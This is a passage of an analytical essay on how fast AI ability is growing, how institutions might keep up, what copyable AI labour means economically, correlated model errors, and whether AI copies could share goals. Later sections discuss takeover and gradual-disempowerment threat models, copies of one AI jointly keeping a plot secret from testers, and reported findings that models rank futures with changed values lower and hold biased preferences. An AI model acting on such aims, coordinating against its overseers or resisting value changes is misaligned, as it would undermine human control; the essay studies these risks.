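| American research effort | 1930s–2000s | 4.3% | 16 years |
| European cities with a printing press | 1450–1500 | 11% | 6.5 years |
| Quality of AI's final research results | 2023–2026 | 77% | 14.6 months |
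| AI time horizon, original trend | 2019–2025 | 3.3-fold | 7 months |
| AI time horizon, latest trend | 2026 | 10-fold | 3.6 months |
| AI's efficiency in choosing experiments | Since December 2025 | 16-fold | 3 months |
| AI research effort | Estimate from 2025 | 25-fold | 2.6 months |

IQ scores have no doubling time because the scale has no true zero. Someone who scores 140 is not twice as intelligent as someone who scores 70.

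Anything that starts from almost nothing can grow quickly in percentage terms, so it is fairer to compare AI with an earlier technology in its early years. Printing presses spread from one city to 205 in fifty years, the fastest historical growth in the table, but the number of cities with presses took about twenty times as long to double as AI's time horizon did in its latest doubling.

But in the historical cases, faster growth did not reliably mean more disruption. American research effort grew faster than book production had, yet it did not lead to religious war. A slow gain can be very disruptive if it undermines an institution that cannot adapt.

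### Why the units do not match

These doubling times depend on what researchers measure. As a square grows, its area doubles twice as often as its side. Nobody knows whether AI ability is more like the side or the area, so a doubling of task length may mean more or less than a doubling of ability.

Task length also measures difficulty, while most of the historical figures measure quantity. METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that a thousand one-hour mathematics problems do not make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could solve them separately. In book production figures, by contrast, printing another thousand copies of an easy pamphlet adds a thousand to the total.

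Even on METR's own scale, equal multiples are not equally difficult for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from a time horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than any single measurement. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take on each task. This changed the doubling time by less than 10 per cent, but systematic errors in the human times could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR's more skilled human testers did the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

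In *TasteVal*, the same experiments give doubling times of 3 and 14.6 months, depending on how ability is measured. An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose an expert scores one point each time the hours spent on a problem double, and so scores 5 after 32 hours. A model that scores 20 per cent higher at every stage reaches 5 after about 18 hours. The model's final result is 1.2 times as good as the expert's, but the model is nearly 1.8 times as efficient. When progress on a problem keeps slowing, a slightly better researcher saves a lot of time.

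Efficiency is the right measure for predicting how soon AI will match a given human result, while final scores are the right measure for predicting how much better the results will become. Final scores suggest slower growth, but even that slower rate is about 18 times that of American research effort in percentage terms.

### Whether speed matters on its own

Chalmers's main objection to Hanson's retirement and bequest contracts is about power. People might have too little to offer advanced AI to outweigh what it could gain by acting otherwise, and it might have little reason to respect human law. Chalmers doubts that similar motives would be enough to protect the weaker side, and gives the example of indigenous societies facing invaders, who can understand property and still take the land.

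Speed can create such a gap even if each machine thinks no better than a person. Chalmers imagines a being that could do in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project did in five years. People could hardly negotiate with it as equals.

Hanson replies that only relative speeds matter. A patient might not mind a cancer developing ten times faster than expected if the search for a cure went a hundred times faster. On this view, familiar ways of managing conflict would still work if laws, markets and contracts sped up along with AI.

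Chalmers partly agrees. He says people inside a uniform speed-up might not notice it, but he expects some processes would not speed up. Human beings are the obvious example. Forethought compares a tenfold acceleration of technology to a century of normal progress with everyone awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. At ten times the speed, the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, wrote that a decision made within twenty-four hours would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

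Hanson's other point, that neighbouring generations had comparable power, may hold between successive generations of AI, but a person would live through many of them. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 only two and a half months after Opus 4.5. At that pace, someone with fifty years left to live would see about 240 releases. Even if each were only slightly more capable than the one before, the last could be far more capable than the person.

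Hanson considered a version of this problem in which the economy still doubled only once every thousand years, but a few people in each generation had their brains preserved in plastic and were revived over the next thousand generations. He doubts that this would make conflict between generations unmanageable. He is probably right about the society as a whole, but the revived people would depend on the goodwill of far more capable strangers. If AI advanced quickly enough, everyone alive today would be in the revived people's position.

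Hanson is right that speed is harmless if everything speeds up equally. Whether people could rely on that depends on how much faster their institutions can adapt.

### A model of institutions catching up

A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose AI ability grows by g doublings a year. Institutions can cope with some level of ability, and the gap G is the number of doublings by which actual ability exceeds it. If institutions close a fraction k of the gap each year, then

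G next year = (1 − k) × G this year + g

The gap stops growing when institutions close as much of it each year as new ability adds. That happens when k × G = g, or

G = g / k

If k is 0.1, institutions would close half of any gap in about six and a half years if ability stopped growing. When ability grows 4 per cent a year, g is 0.057 doublings a year and the gap settles at about 0.6 doublings, so ability is roughly one and a half times what institutions can cope with. If ability doubles every six months, g is 2 and the gap settles at 20 doublings, a factor of about a million.

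The larger gap takes decades to build. It starts at zero and reaches 2 doublings after one year, about 8 after five and 13 after ten. AI may well hit limits before it gets that far. But if AI ability stopped growing after five years, institutions would still need about twenty more years to narrow the gap to one doubling.

Nobody has measured k, and real societies have many institutions that adapt at different speeds, but k has probably been well below 0.1 at times. With k at 0.02, the growth of book production between 1475 and 1550 would eventually leave a gap of about 2 doublings, much larger than the gap from 4 per cent growth when k is 0.1. The Catholic Church changed so slowly that it fell behind even though book production grew slowly.

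AI could also help institutions adapt by drafting regulations, finding weaknesses in them and advising the people who apply them. If this raised k from 0.1 to 0.5, a doubling every six months would leave a gap of 4 doublings instead of 20. Hanson's argument works if institutions can keep the gap at 0.6, but they would have to adapt about 35 times faster, doing in three and a half months what now takes ten years.

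They probably can't do that if part of the work has to happen at human speed. Let T be the time that institutions need to adapt, which is 1/k, so that the gap is g × T. If AI speeds up only some of the work, by a factor s, then

T = fixed time + (flexible time / s)

If five of the ten years cannot be shortened, T stays above five years and the gap stays above 10 doublings, however much AI speeds up the other five. If only one year cannot be shortened, the gap could fall to about 2 doublings. Finding out which steps cannot be sped up therefore matters more than making the others a little faster.

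### The case for slow effects

In this model, g should represent the AI ability that people actually use, which may grow much more slowly than ability on tests. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make this case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They separate progress in AI methods from building useful products, and both from adoption, which depends on how fast people and organisations can change. Electric motors, for example, took decades to transform factories because owners had to redesign buildings and ways of working around them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread over decades too, especially in work where mistakes are dangerous.

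The economist Tyler Cowen argues that human bottlenecks matter more as AI gets better. If AI produced ten times as many promising drugs, patients would still have to wait for regulators to approve them. He has guessed that AI will raise annual economic growth by about half a percentage point. That would make a large difference over a few decades but might be hard to notice in any single year.

A 2026 study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent (described in MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*). Downloads did not rise to match. Someone still has to decide what to build, test it and persuade people to use it.

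A 180 per cent rise is about 1.5 doublings, and a 30 per cent rise is about 0.4, roughly a quarter as many. If only a quarter of the doublings in AI ability reached finished products, a doubling every six months would count as one every two years, and the gap in the model would settle at 5 instead of 20. This is only an illustration of how much adoption could matter, since 180 per cent was the largest effect found and companies may release more software as they reorganise.

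AI companies' own work also looks harder than the benchmarks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared real tasks at OpenAI and Google with estimates based on METR's trend. For an 80 per cent success rate, the estimated task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's.

If that difference stayed constant, it would only mean a delay: a factor of 33 is about five doublings, which take about eighteen months at the latest rate. But Naam finds that the difference is growing. Between June and October, the length of task that AI could complete in OpenAI's real work rose much more slowly than the benchmark trend predicts. A growing difference is a stronger objection to fast forecasts, though four months is a short record.

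Poor judgement seems to be one reason for the shortfall. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, but its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In political science, Hall and Myers found that the newest models designed better studies than a leading researcher had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions (*Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, 2026). OpenAI's agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks lasting two to four hours and failed 75 per cent of complex coding tasks involving inference, or running a trained model (Udinmwen, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, 2026).

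*TasteVal* gives mixed support to this view. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method, as often happens in real research, two models' efficiency roughly halved. But the drop was similar for the older and newer models, so the test gave no sign that progress would be slower on messier problems. None of the 540 AI submissions they classified contained a newly invented component, but neither did any of the human experts' submissions.

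Slow adoption also describes hospitals better than it describes AI companies, which can use their own models without waiting for customers. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimates that AI capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). Most of the speed-up probably comes from AI's help with research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot easily judge how firm the estimate is.

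If AI speeds up its own development, g will rise over time and the gap will grow faster than the model predicts. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation puts superintelligence within a year. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's researchers are writing more code and running more experiments, but the company expects bottlenecks to keep overall progress from speeding up as much, and people still choose its research priorities.

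The case for slow effects is therefore strongest for the wider economy, where many separate organisations must each decide to change. It is weaker for AI research and any other use a small group can begin on its own. Mathematicians had to respond to AI's results whether or not their departments had adopted AI.

### Adjustments that can be hurried

Institutions can speed up work that is mainly reading, writing and calculating. A benefits office could process claims faster, and a regulator could use AI to sort thousands of public comments or test a draft rule for loopholes. A parliament can pass an emergency law in days if enough members agree. Forethought recommends removing unnecessary obstacles to governments' use of AI and designing some new institutions before they are needed, because preparation can shorten the later adjustment.

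AI can speed up other work only up to a point. It might help an adult learn a new trade, but the person still has to practise and find an employer. Engineers can design a power station faster than builders can build it. Judges could read summaries of the evidence, but a defendant also needs time to understand the accusation and answer it.

Some adjustments take a fixed amount of time. A trial that measures whether patients survive for five years takes five years to run. Voters cannot judge the long-term effects of a policy before those effects appear, even if elections are held more often. A child takes about two decades to grow up, and schools take about four decades to train a whole new workforce. If AI ability doubled every six months, it would double forty times before a child born now turned twenty.

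Where people cannot adjust faster, they can still try to slow the change they are adjusting to. In the model, halving the growth of AI ability narrows the gap as much as doubling how fast institutions adjust. A government could slow the change one area at a time, for example by letting AI advise judges for some years before deciding whether AI should rule on any cases itself.

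## What changes when minds can be copied and owned

A society takes about two decades to raise and train each new engineer, who has to learn much of what earlier engineers already knew. An AI company trains a model once and can then copy it immediately and at low cost, running as many copies as its chips allow, each with all the skills of the original. None of the historical gains in collective human cognition had this copyability.

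If training costs F, running one copy for a year costs c, and a company runs N copies, the average cost of a copy in its first year is

F/N + c

Suppose training an AI costs $1 billion and running each copy costs $10,000. A single copy would cost just over $1 billion, but a million copies would cost $11,000 each because they would share the training cost. A school also saves money by teaching thirty children at once, but each child still has to learn the material.

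A company can also redeploy copies much faster than a country can retrain people. It can shut half of them down overnight, or load a different model onto the same chips. Governments would get less warning than they did with schooling. They can count data centres under construction, as they once counted children in classrooms, but a new model can, on the day it comes out, change what all the chips inside can do.

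### How many copies existing chips could run

The research group Epoch AI has published most of the figures needed for a rough estimate. Its *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) covers Nvidia's Blackwell chips and the model Kimi K2.6. Nvidia had sold about 3.4 million of these chips by the end of 2025, and they made up roughly 40 per cent of the world's AI computing power. In May 2026, Kimi K2.6 was the most capable open-weight model, meaning one that anyone can download and run.

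1. An AI agent writing software typically reads about 25,000 tokens for every 1,000 it writes. With requests of that size, the chips could write 6 billion tokens a second.
2. Epoch AI assumes that users want at least 35 tokens a second. At that speed, the chips could run 6 billion / 35, or about 170 million copies at once.
3. Over 24 hours, those copies would write about 520 trillion tokens.
4. In Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, from October 2025, GPT-5 typically needed 100,000 to 1 million tokens for a software task that takes a person an hour. An eight-hour day of human work therefore takes 0.8 to 8 million tokens, so the chips could do 65 to 650 million days' work every day.

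The answer depends heavily on how much each copy has to read:

| Tokens read per 1,000 written | Tokens written per second | Copies at once | Human workdays per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 570 million | 220 million to 2.2 billion |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 170 million | 65 to 650 million |
| 128,000 | 500 million | 14 million | 5 to 54 million |

Converting tokens into human work is the weakest step. In its other method, Epoch AI assumes that people think at about 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in a working day. That would raise the middle row to 2.2 billion workdays.

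The estimate also assumes that every chip runs only this model, although companies need many of their chips for research and training. The same chips could run fewer copies of a better model. GPT-5.5 cost customers 7.5 times as much per token as Kimi K2.6. Epoch AI guesses that half of GPT-5.5's price was profit and that Kimi sold at close to cost. If so, GPT-5.5 would be almost four times as expensive to run, and the chips could run about 46 million copies of it. But Epoch AI expected capacity to grow 3.4-fold a year, so all these copy counts may have more than tripled by the end of 2026.

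The conversion covers only tasks that AI can already do, so it doesn't mean that 65 million people could lose their jobs tomorrow. But on those tasks, even 65 million workdays a day is about twice what the world's 30 million software engineers can supply.

One company can control a large share of this labour. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI could deploy about 7 million "digital workers" in 2025, with a 90 per cent range from 400,000 to 300 million. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* predicts that by the end of 2027 a leading company could run a million superintelligent copies at fifty times human thinking speed, using 6 per cent of its computing power.

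### Workers who keep nothing for themselves

Katja Grace returned to cognitive labour in April 2026 with *AI: cognitive labor glut + new guys*. She compares AI to the invention of farming, because people used to rely on whatever thoughts human minds happened to produce and are now building factories to produce them. Societies have increased cognitive labour before, by having more children and giving people better ideas and tools, but this was slow and always depended on human brains.

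New people also need goods and services, so the immigrants to Israel created work as well as doing it. An AI system uses chips and electricity, but its earnings go to its owner, so its effect on demand for other goods and services depends on how the owner spends the money.

In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* (2026), the economist Alex Imas describes an extreme case in which machines take over all the work in an economy that produces only fish and coconuts. The workers lose their wages and stop buying. Each owner wants only ten of each good, 200 items in all, so machines that could produce 10,000 sit mostly idle and output falls. Real owners can always spend more on land, buildings or further machines, so a general collapse in demand seems unlikely. But the economy would produce what the owners wanted, and people without income would have little influence over it.

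Grace also points out that everyone is born with one brain's worth of cognitive labour. A chief executive may indirectly control a million times as much, but employees keep part of theirs, if only because it is hard to sell it all. They use that part to follow politics, negotiate and work out whom to trust.

AI could dilute this. Suppose people sell half their thinking and keep half. If companies then add AI labour equal to ten times all human thinking, the share that people keep for themselves falls from 50 per cent of the total to 0.5/11, or about 4.5 per cent. They still have as many hours to think about an election or a contract, but the other side may put far more thinking into its campaign or terms. Renting AI would offset some of this if the systems people can afford are good enough and serve their interests.

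Grace thinks that a vast amount of new cognitive labour would be "actively great" on its own, and that a more unequal distribution would be bad but not fatal. She is more afraid that the AI systems themselves will control much of the labour, if companies build them as agents with their own aims.

Two days later, in *AI unemployment and AI extinction are often the same*, she argued that people who can no longer compete for jobs would probably lose at politics and persuasion too. That is plausible if AI is better than people at everything, but less convincing for the years before that, when the law could still reserve votes and public offices for people who had lost their jobs.

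### Extra workers or extra goods

In *Applying traditional economic thinking to AGI* (January 2025), AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes describes two well-supported expectations economists have that conflict when applied to artificial general intelligence (AGI). By AGI he means a package of chips, software, electricity and remotely operated robots that can do what ambitious human adults do, including founding companies.

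The first expectation is that labour keeps its value when the population grows, because an economy has no fixed amount of work to share out and people eventually find new things to do. The second is that when demand for a product rises, its price eventually falls, because manufacturers build more factories and get better at making it.

AGI would be both a worker and a product. If the rule for workers holds, AI labour will stay expensive because there will always be more valuable work for it, and people can still earn a living. If the rule for goods holds, manufacturers will keep producing AI until it is cheap, and anyone who competes with it will have to accept a similar price.

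Byrnes argues that the price of AI at any moment depends on which is faster, finding new uses for it or making more of it. If both continue, the economy would grow by far more than 100 per cent a year. Most economists think that is absurd, because nothing like it has ever happened. The trilemma is that an economist cannot believe at once that extra labour keeps its value, that manufactured goods get cheaper and that growth never explodes.

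For human workers, the important limit is the cost of the alternative. If an AI system costs c an hour and needs a hours to match an hour of a person's work, an employer who cares only about the result will pay at most

wage = a × c

Byrnes guesses that human-level AI would eventually cost well under ten cents an hour. If it matched people hour for hour, nobody could earn more than ten cents an hour competing with it. If it needed 200 hours to do what a person does in one, the limit would be $20 an hour. A person's pay would therefore depend on finding work that AI does very badly or that customers want a human to do.

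Some work is valued partly because humans do it. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* gives the example of concerts, where part of what the audience pays for is human performers. A commenter on Byrnes's essay mentioned jury service and chess tournaments, which people still play in although computers are unbeatable. In the same discussion, Byrnes wrote that if people can sell only to one another while buying everything else from AI, their money will run out unless they also have income from property, welfare or charity.

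The commenter who mentioned chess thought that wages might fall relative to other prices but still buy more manufactured goods, because those goods would get cheaper even faster. People could then live in what now counts as luxury, except perhaps in housing, while their wealth was insignificant compared with that of the owners of capital. Byrnes largely agreed, provided that some people own capital, nobody seizes it and governments can still enforce laws that protect people.

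Tyler Cowen takes a less dramatic view, which a reader quoted in response to a later Byrnes essay, *Four ways learning econ makes people dumber re future AI*. Cowen sees AI as partly extra labour, partly extra capital and partly higher productivity, but not fully described by any of these. That fits present systems, which still need people to direct and check them, whereas Byrnes's argument applies to systems that no longer need this.

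The Israeli evidence is less reassuring about wages than it first appears. Israeli employers who faced high pay for engineers could not increase the supply of Soviet immigrants. That supply depended on Soviet politics, and the inflow slowed. If human pay rises above the cost of AI that can do the same work, companies have a reason to build more AI until the difference disappears. Population growth and immigration show that an economy can absorb a great deal of additional labour, but not that existing workers will keep their wages when companies can build more AI to do the same work.

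### When institutions no longer need people's labour

Being useful has helped people get decent treatment as well as income. Governments have needed taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and companies have needed staff and customers, so both have had a reason to treat people reasonably well even where leaders cared little about them. In 2025 Kulveit and colleagues argued that AI could remove this reason little by little, a process they called gradual disempowerment.

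"Gradual Disempowerment" describes three linked changes. In the economy, AI replaces people first as workers and then as decision-makers. In culture, AI produces more and more of what people read and watch. Until now, a culture that left its members unable to work or raise children tended to die out, but AI could keep such a culture going. In politics, a state that relies on machines for revenue and administration has less reason to listen to its citizens. Losing influence in one of these areas makes it harder for people to keep it in the others, and they could lose control permanently without any machine seizing power.

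Oil-rich states offer a partial precedent, because a government that lives on oil revenue depends less on taxing its people. Some of these governments have neglected or repressed their citizens. Norway's did not, probably because the country had a strong democracy before it found oil. This suggests that good institutions can survive when a government depends less on its people's taxes, although Norway still needed its people to work.

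*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) accepts that wages may disappear but denies that everyone would lose power. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If AI systems do earn wages, governments can tax them. People would still decide which films, news and advice to pay for. The leaders of the main states and AI companies would be few enough to negotiate with one another, and they could ask truthful AI advisers whether they were about to lose control. The essay estimates that extreme concentration of power and a catastrophe caused by AI that doesn't do what people want are each about ten times as likely as everyone losing power even though AI does what people want.

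This is a good objection to the claim that everybody would lose, but it is much less comforting to people with no capital. The essay itself predicts that only a small fraction of humanity will own significant assets and that economic power will become far more concentrated. Smooth absorption requires the existing population to keep control, and control by a few thousand of its members would hardly meet that condition.

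The essay also expects a gradual change to give people time to notice and respond, with AI's help. Their ability to respond depends on when they act. For example, workers who want a share of the profits have more bargaining power while a strike would still stop production.

Jedlička (2026), *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects on sociological grounds that these scenarios leave out resistance. Jedlička accuses Kulveit and colleagues of describing only the feedback that makes matters worse, as if societies would slide towards disaster without organising against it. People also act on what they expect, so a rumour that a bank is about to fail can cause the failure by making customers withdraw their money. Similarly, fear of advanced AI could bring strikes, bans or political upheaval before the technology arrives. If Jedlička is right, people are less likely to lose power quietly, but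 smooth absorption is also less likely, because the conflict could be severe.

### Why a crowd of copies is less wise

The historical gains also added different minds. When many people guess the weight of an ox, some guess too high and others too low, so the average can be better than almost any individual guess. If n people make errors of typical size σ, and the correlation between any two people's errors is ρ, the typical error of their average is

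σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

Averaging a hundred guesses cuts the typical error to a tenth of its original size if their errors are uncorrelated, but only to 71 per cent if the errors have a correlation of 0.5. With that correlation, adding another million guesses makes almost no difference.

Copies of one model have the same training and therefore many of the same blind spots. Using models from different companies should help, but perhaps not by much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. Across 71 models on one public leaderboard, pairs did so 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked wrong answers at random. Across 349 models on another leaderboard, the average was 42 per cent, compared with about 13 per cent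 at random.

Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even from different companies. Better models may therefore be less useful as checks on one another. Comparing the models with random guessing somewhat exaggerates the problem, because many people would also choose the same tempting wrong answer. A mistake in the answer key would also make accurate models seem to share an error.

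Kim and colleagues then simulated hiring, using real CVs and job descriptions. Each employer interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers ranked applicants independently at random, only 0.3 per cent of applicants (0.75²⁰) would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 per cent got none. Some of those applicants were probably unsuitable, and human recruiters would also have agreed to reject them, but an applicant whom the models wrongly reject has fewer other employers to try.

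The evidence on open-ended questions is more disputed. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), by Jiang and colleagues, collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to requests such as writing a metaphor about time. On average, the 50 most similar answers to each request came from about eight models, whereas all 50 might have come from one if every model had its own style.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, found this evidence weaker than it looked. Answers to the same request share a subject and a format, so they score as similar even when their ideas differ. Between 20 and 32 per cent of pairs with different ideas passed the original study's threshold for similarity. The original answers still passed it two to three times as often, so some of the effect remained. In a new set of 750 metaphors from 15 models, 80.5 per cent compared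 time to a river. Time was among the least varied of twelve topics, and changing the prompt reliably produced more variety.

Neither study compared the models with people. Wenger and Kenett (2025), cited by Kim and colleagues, made that comparison on creative tasks and found that models' answers resembled one another much more than people's did. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) also collected human answers, and found that similar answers from 23 models were common across 13 languages. There is now fairly good evidence that models' answers vary less than people's, though how much less depends on the task and the prompt.

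In his work on population growth, Michael Kremer assumed that twice as many people would have twice as many ideas. A million copies of one mind that all think of the same idea first do not have a million ideas. Their owner can still get an enormous amount of work from them by giving them different instructions and different parts of a problem, but adding copies will not reveal a mistaken assumption that they all share.

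### Repairs and access

Shared faults are also easier to repair. A company that finds a fault in its model can correct every copy in a single update, whereas doctors must each learn that a treatment does harm, and some will ignore the news. Copies could share useful discoveries in the same way. Epoch AI suggests that millions of them might pool what they learn from their work and so fill gaps in their skills much faster than people do.

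Copying advisers can leave the average number of mistakes unchanged while making the worst case much worse. Suppose a thousand advisers each have a 1 per cent chance of giving disastrous advice on a given day. If their errors are independent, about ten will give such advice, and clients can ask one of the others. If the advisers are copies with identical errors, there is a 99 per cent chance that none will and a 1 per cent chance that all will. Quickly fixing every copy limits the damage if somebody notices in time, but a bad update also reaches every copy at once, and a developer cannot recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

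Open-weight models make it harder for a few companies to keep the best abilities to themselves. In May 2026 Epoch AI rated Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model, close to the level GPT-5 had reached the previous August. Kimi K2.6 cost much less than the newest closed models, but it was still 8 points behind GPT-5.5, a closed model from that April, on Epoch's capabilities index.

No single developer dominates, either. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI used the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips, Google DeepMind 1.6 million and Anthropic 1.2 million. The margins of error for OpenAI and DeepMind overlap so much that either could have been ahead. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* adds that most of the world's AI computing power is probably used outside frontier labs.

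Ownership of the chips is more concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs. Competition between these companies can keep prices down, and a small firm or a university can rent enough computing power to run a few copies of a good model, but few organisations can afford enough to run a million. A person who learned to read in 1700 could use the skill without asking anyone, whereas most people who use AI depend on a company that can raise the price or withdraw the service.

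## Whether the new minds share goals

A million copies of one model would be much harder to control if they all worked towards an aim of their own. Past gains in collective cognition carried little risk of this kind, because the people who gained new abilities wanted different things. Protestants and Catholics, for example, used the printing press against each other. Nobody organised the literate against the illiterate, or people with high IQ scores against everyone else. The new readers and graduates had ordinary human motives, such as caring for their children, and many had learned the norms of the society they were joining at school. Families with a house, a job or savings also had something to lose if the courts and banks collapsed.

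Conflicting aims tend to cancel out. Suppose N agents each push a government's policy one step to the left or to the right. If the correlation between any two agents' choices is ρ, the typical net push is

√(N + N(N − 1)ρ)

If a million agents each push policy one step in either direction, they typically move it about 1,000 steps when they choose independently and a million when they all choose alike. A correlation of only 0.01 between their choices is enough to move it about 100,000 steps, so AI systems would not need identical aims to have a large combined effect. People also form parties and armies to push in the same direction, but this takes persuasion or pay, and their opponents can do the same.

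### Consistent aims and good aims

Goal coherence is how far the actions of an agent or group of agents serve one consistent set of aims. A person who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water should also prefer tea to water. If they instead prefer water to tea, their preferences are circular, and they might keep paying to swap drinks without ending up better off. If an agent can compare every pair of outcomes and has no circular preferences, we can give each outcome a number, called its utility, that is higher for outcomes the agent prefers.

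A group can lack coherent goals even if each member has them. Two chess players each consistently try to win, but together they do not push the game towards any one result.

Coherence is also different from having good aims. A careful poisoner is more coherent than a kind but disorganized doctor. More coherence makes an agent with good aims more useful and one with bad aims more dangerous.

Grace points out that no physical system can be perfectly coherent, because working out the best action in every situation would take too much computation. She calls anything that pushes towards a goal without perfectly maximising it a "pseudo-agent". A thermostat is a very simple example. A more capable thermostat might also open the windows, and an extremely capable one might build a mining empire to pay for keeping the room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit. Grace doubts that customers want the extreme version,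 since employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways. Her argument is persuasive for a machine that tidies houses, but less so for one that looks for a cure for cancer, because nobody can write down the steps to a cure in advance.

An incoherent system also won't necessarily make itself coherent. In Grace's example, an agent prefers apples to bananas, values bananas and oranges equally, and prefers oranges to pears but pears to apples. It notices it is inconsistent about oranges and pears, so it decides to value them equally. Its preferences are still circular. Grace admits that changes like this are probably rarer than changes that help.

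### Companies and states

Organisations are the closest human example of superhuman ability directed at a common aim. Staff at an aircraft manufacturer work towards a shared aim for at least part of the day, and together they can design an airliner that none of the company's engineers could design alone.

Grace uses companies to test the usual argument for AI risk, which she summarises roughly like this:

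1. Superhuman AI systems will probably pursue goals.
2. Those goals will probably be disastrous for people, because nobody knows how to give a system exactly the right ones.
3. Such capable systems could take control of the future, so the future will probably be very bad.

Most of this argument still seems to apply if we replace "AI systems" with "corporations". A company pursues revenue, nobody knows how to make it care about exactly what people care about, and it can do far more than any individual. Companies cause real harm, but few people expect them to end humanity. Grace concludes that the argument proves too much. If companies are safer because they consist of people, or because they are less intelligent or less coherent than AI would be, the argument needs that as a premise.

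Those differences are large. Employees have their own interests, and a manager who wants a promotion may hide bad news from the board. Employees can also refuse an order or tell a journalist about it. If each member of a plot has an independent 1 per cent chance of exposing it, a group of ten will keep the secret about 90 per cent of the time, but a group of a thousand only about once in 23,000 attempts. A company can't copy its most loyal employee, so it has to keep hiring people whose loyalty is untested.

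Copies of one AI might all keep a plot secret or all reveal it. Their developer could try to find out which by testing one copy with thousands of imaginary plots, but the results would be useful only if the copies behaved the same way outside the test.

States are a more worrying comparison because they are more powerful than companies. Governments have started world wars, murdered millions of their own citizens and built enough nuclear weapons to devastate much of the world. They did this with human staff who could, in principle, have refused. Refusal sometimes helped, as in 1983, when a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, decided it was a false alarm. But under Hitler and Stalin, enough people obeyed from belief, fear or habit for the killing to go ahead. Many did only a small part of the work and could tell themselves somebody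 else was responsible.

Companies have also behaved like states when nothing stronger stopped them. The East India Company, a trading firm, conquered much of India with its own army and ruled there until the British government took over in 1858. The relatively good record of modern companies therefore depends partly on governments that can fine them, break them up or jail their directors. Governments have no such authority above them, and resistance from other governments is the main reason none has ruled the world. Superhuman AI would be more like a company until governments could no longer restrain it, when it would become more like a state.

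### Consistent preferences in larger models

Whether AI systems are more coherent than companies is partly an empirical question. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested 23 language models on 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They repeatedly asked each model which of two outcomes it preferred, swapping the order to check that it was not just choosing whichever came first.

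They then looked for a utility scale that would explain the choices. Each outcome has an average utility μ and a variance σ², which allows for some inconsistency:

P(x chosen over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the difference into a probability. If x has an average utility of 1 and y has an average of 0.5, each with a variance of 0.125, the model should choose x about 84 per cent of the time. The better the scale predicts a model's choices, the more coherent its preferences are.

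The scale fitted larger models better. Circular preferences among three outcomes fell below 1 per cent in the largest models, compared with 25 per cent for random answers. The largest models also named their highest-ranked option in answer to more than 60 per cent of open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire.

Some of these consistent preferences were bad. OpenAI's GPT-4o implicitly valued one Japanese life as much as about ten American lives, and its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Mazeika and colleagues note that, when asked directly, it may deny preferring one country's people over another's.

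Larger models also had more similar preferences to one another, which Mazeika and colleagues attribute to overlapping training data. But similar preferences can lead to conflict instead of joint action, as when two people both want the last seat on a train. *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?*, a reply to Hanson, similarly notes that two people may both value pleasure, but each may want it only for themselves. Copies of a model might compete for chips if each valued only its own survival, but they would have a reason to cooperate if they all valued the survival of the model or some particular state of the world.

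This is good evidence that large models answer questions about hypothetical outcomes consistently, but weak evidence that they pursue long-term aims, because a model gives up nothing by choosing "A" or "B". Larger models gave lower rankings to futures in which their values had changed, but Mazeika and colleagues say this does not show that current models actively resist such changes.

### Inconsistent mistakes on long tasks

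Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied what models do when they fail. They divided a model's errors into two parts:

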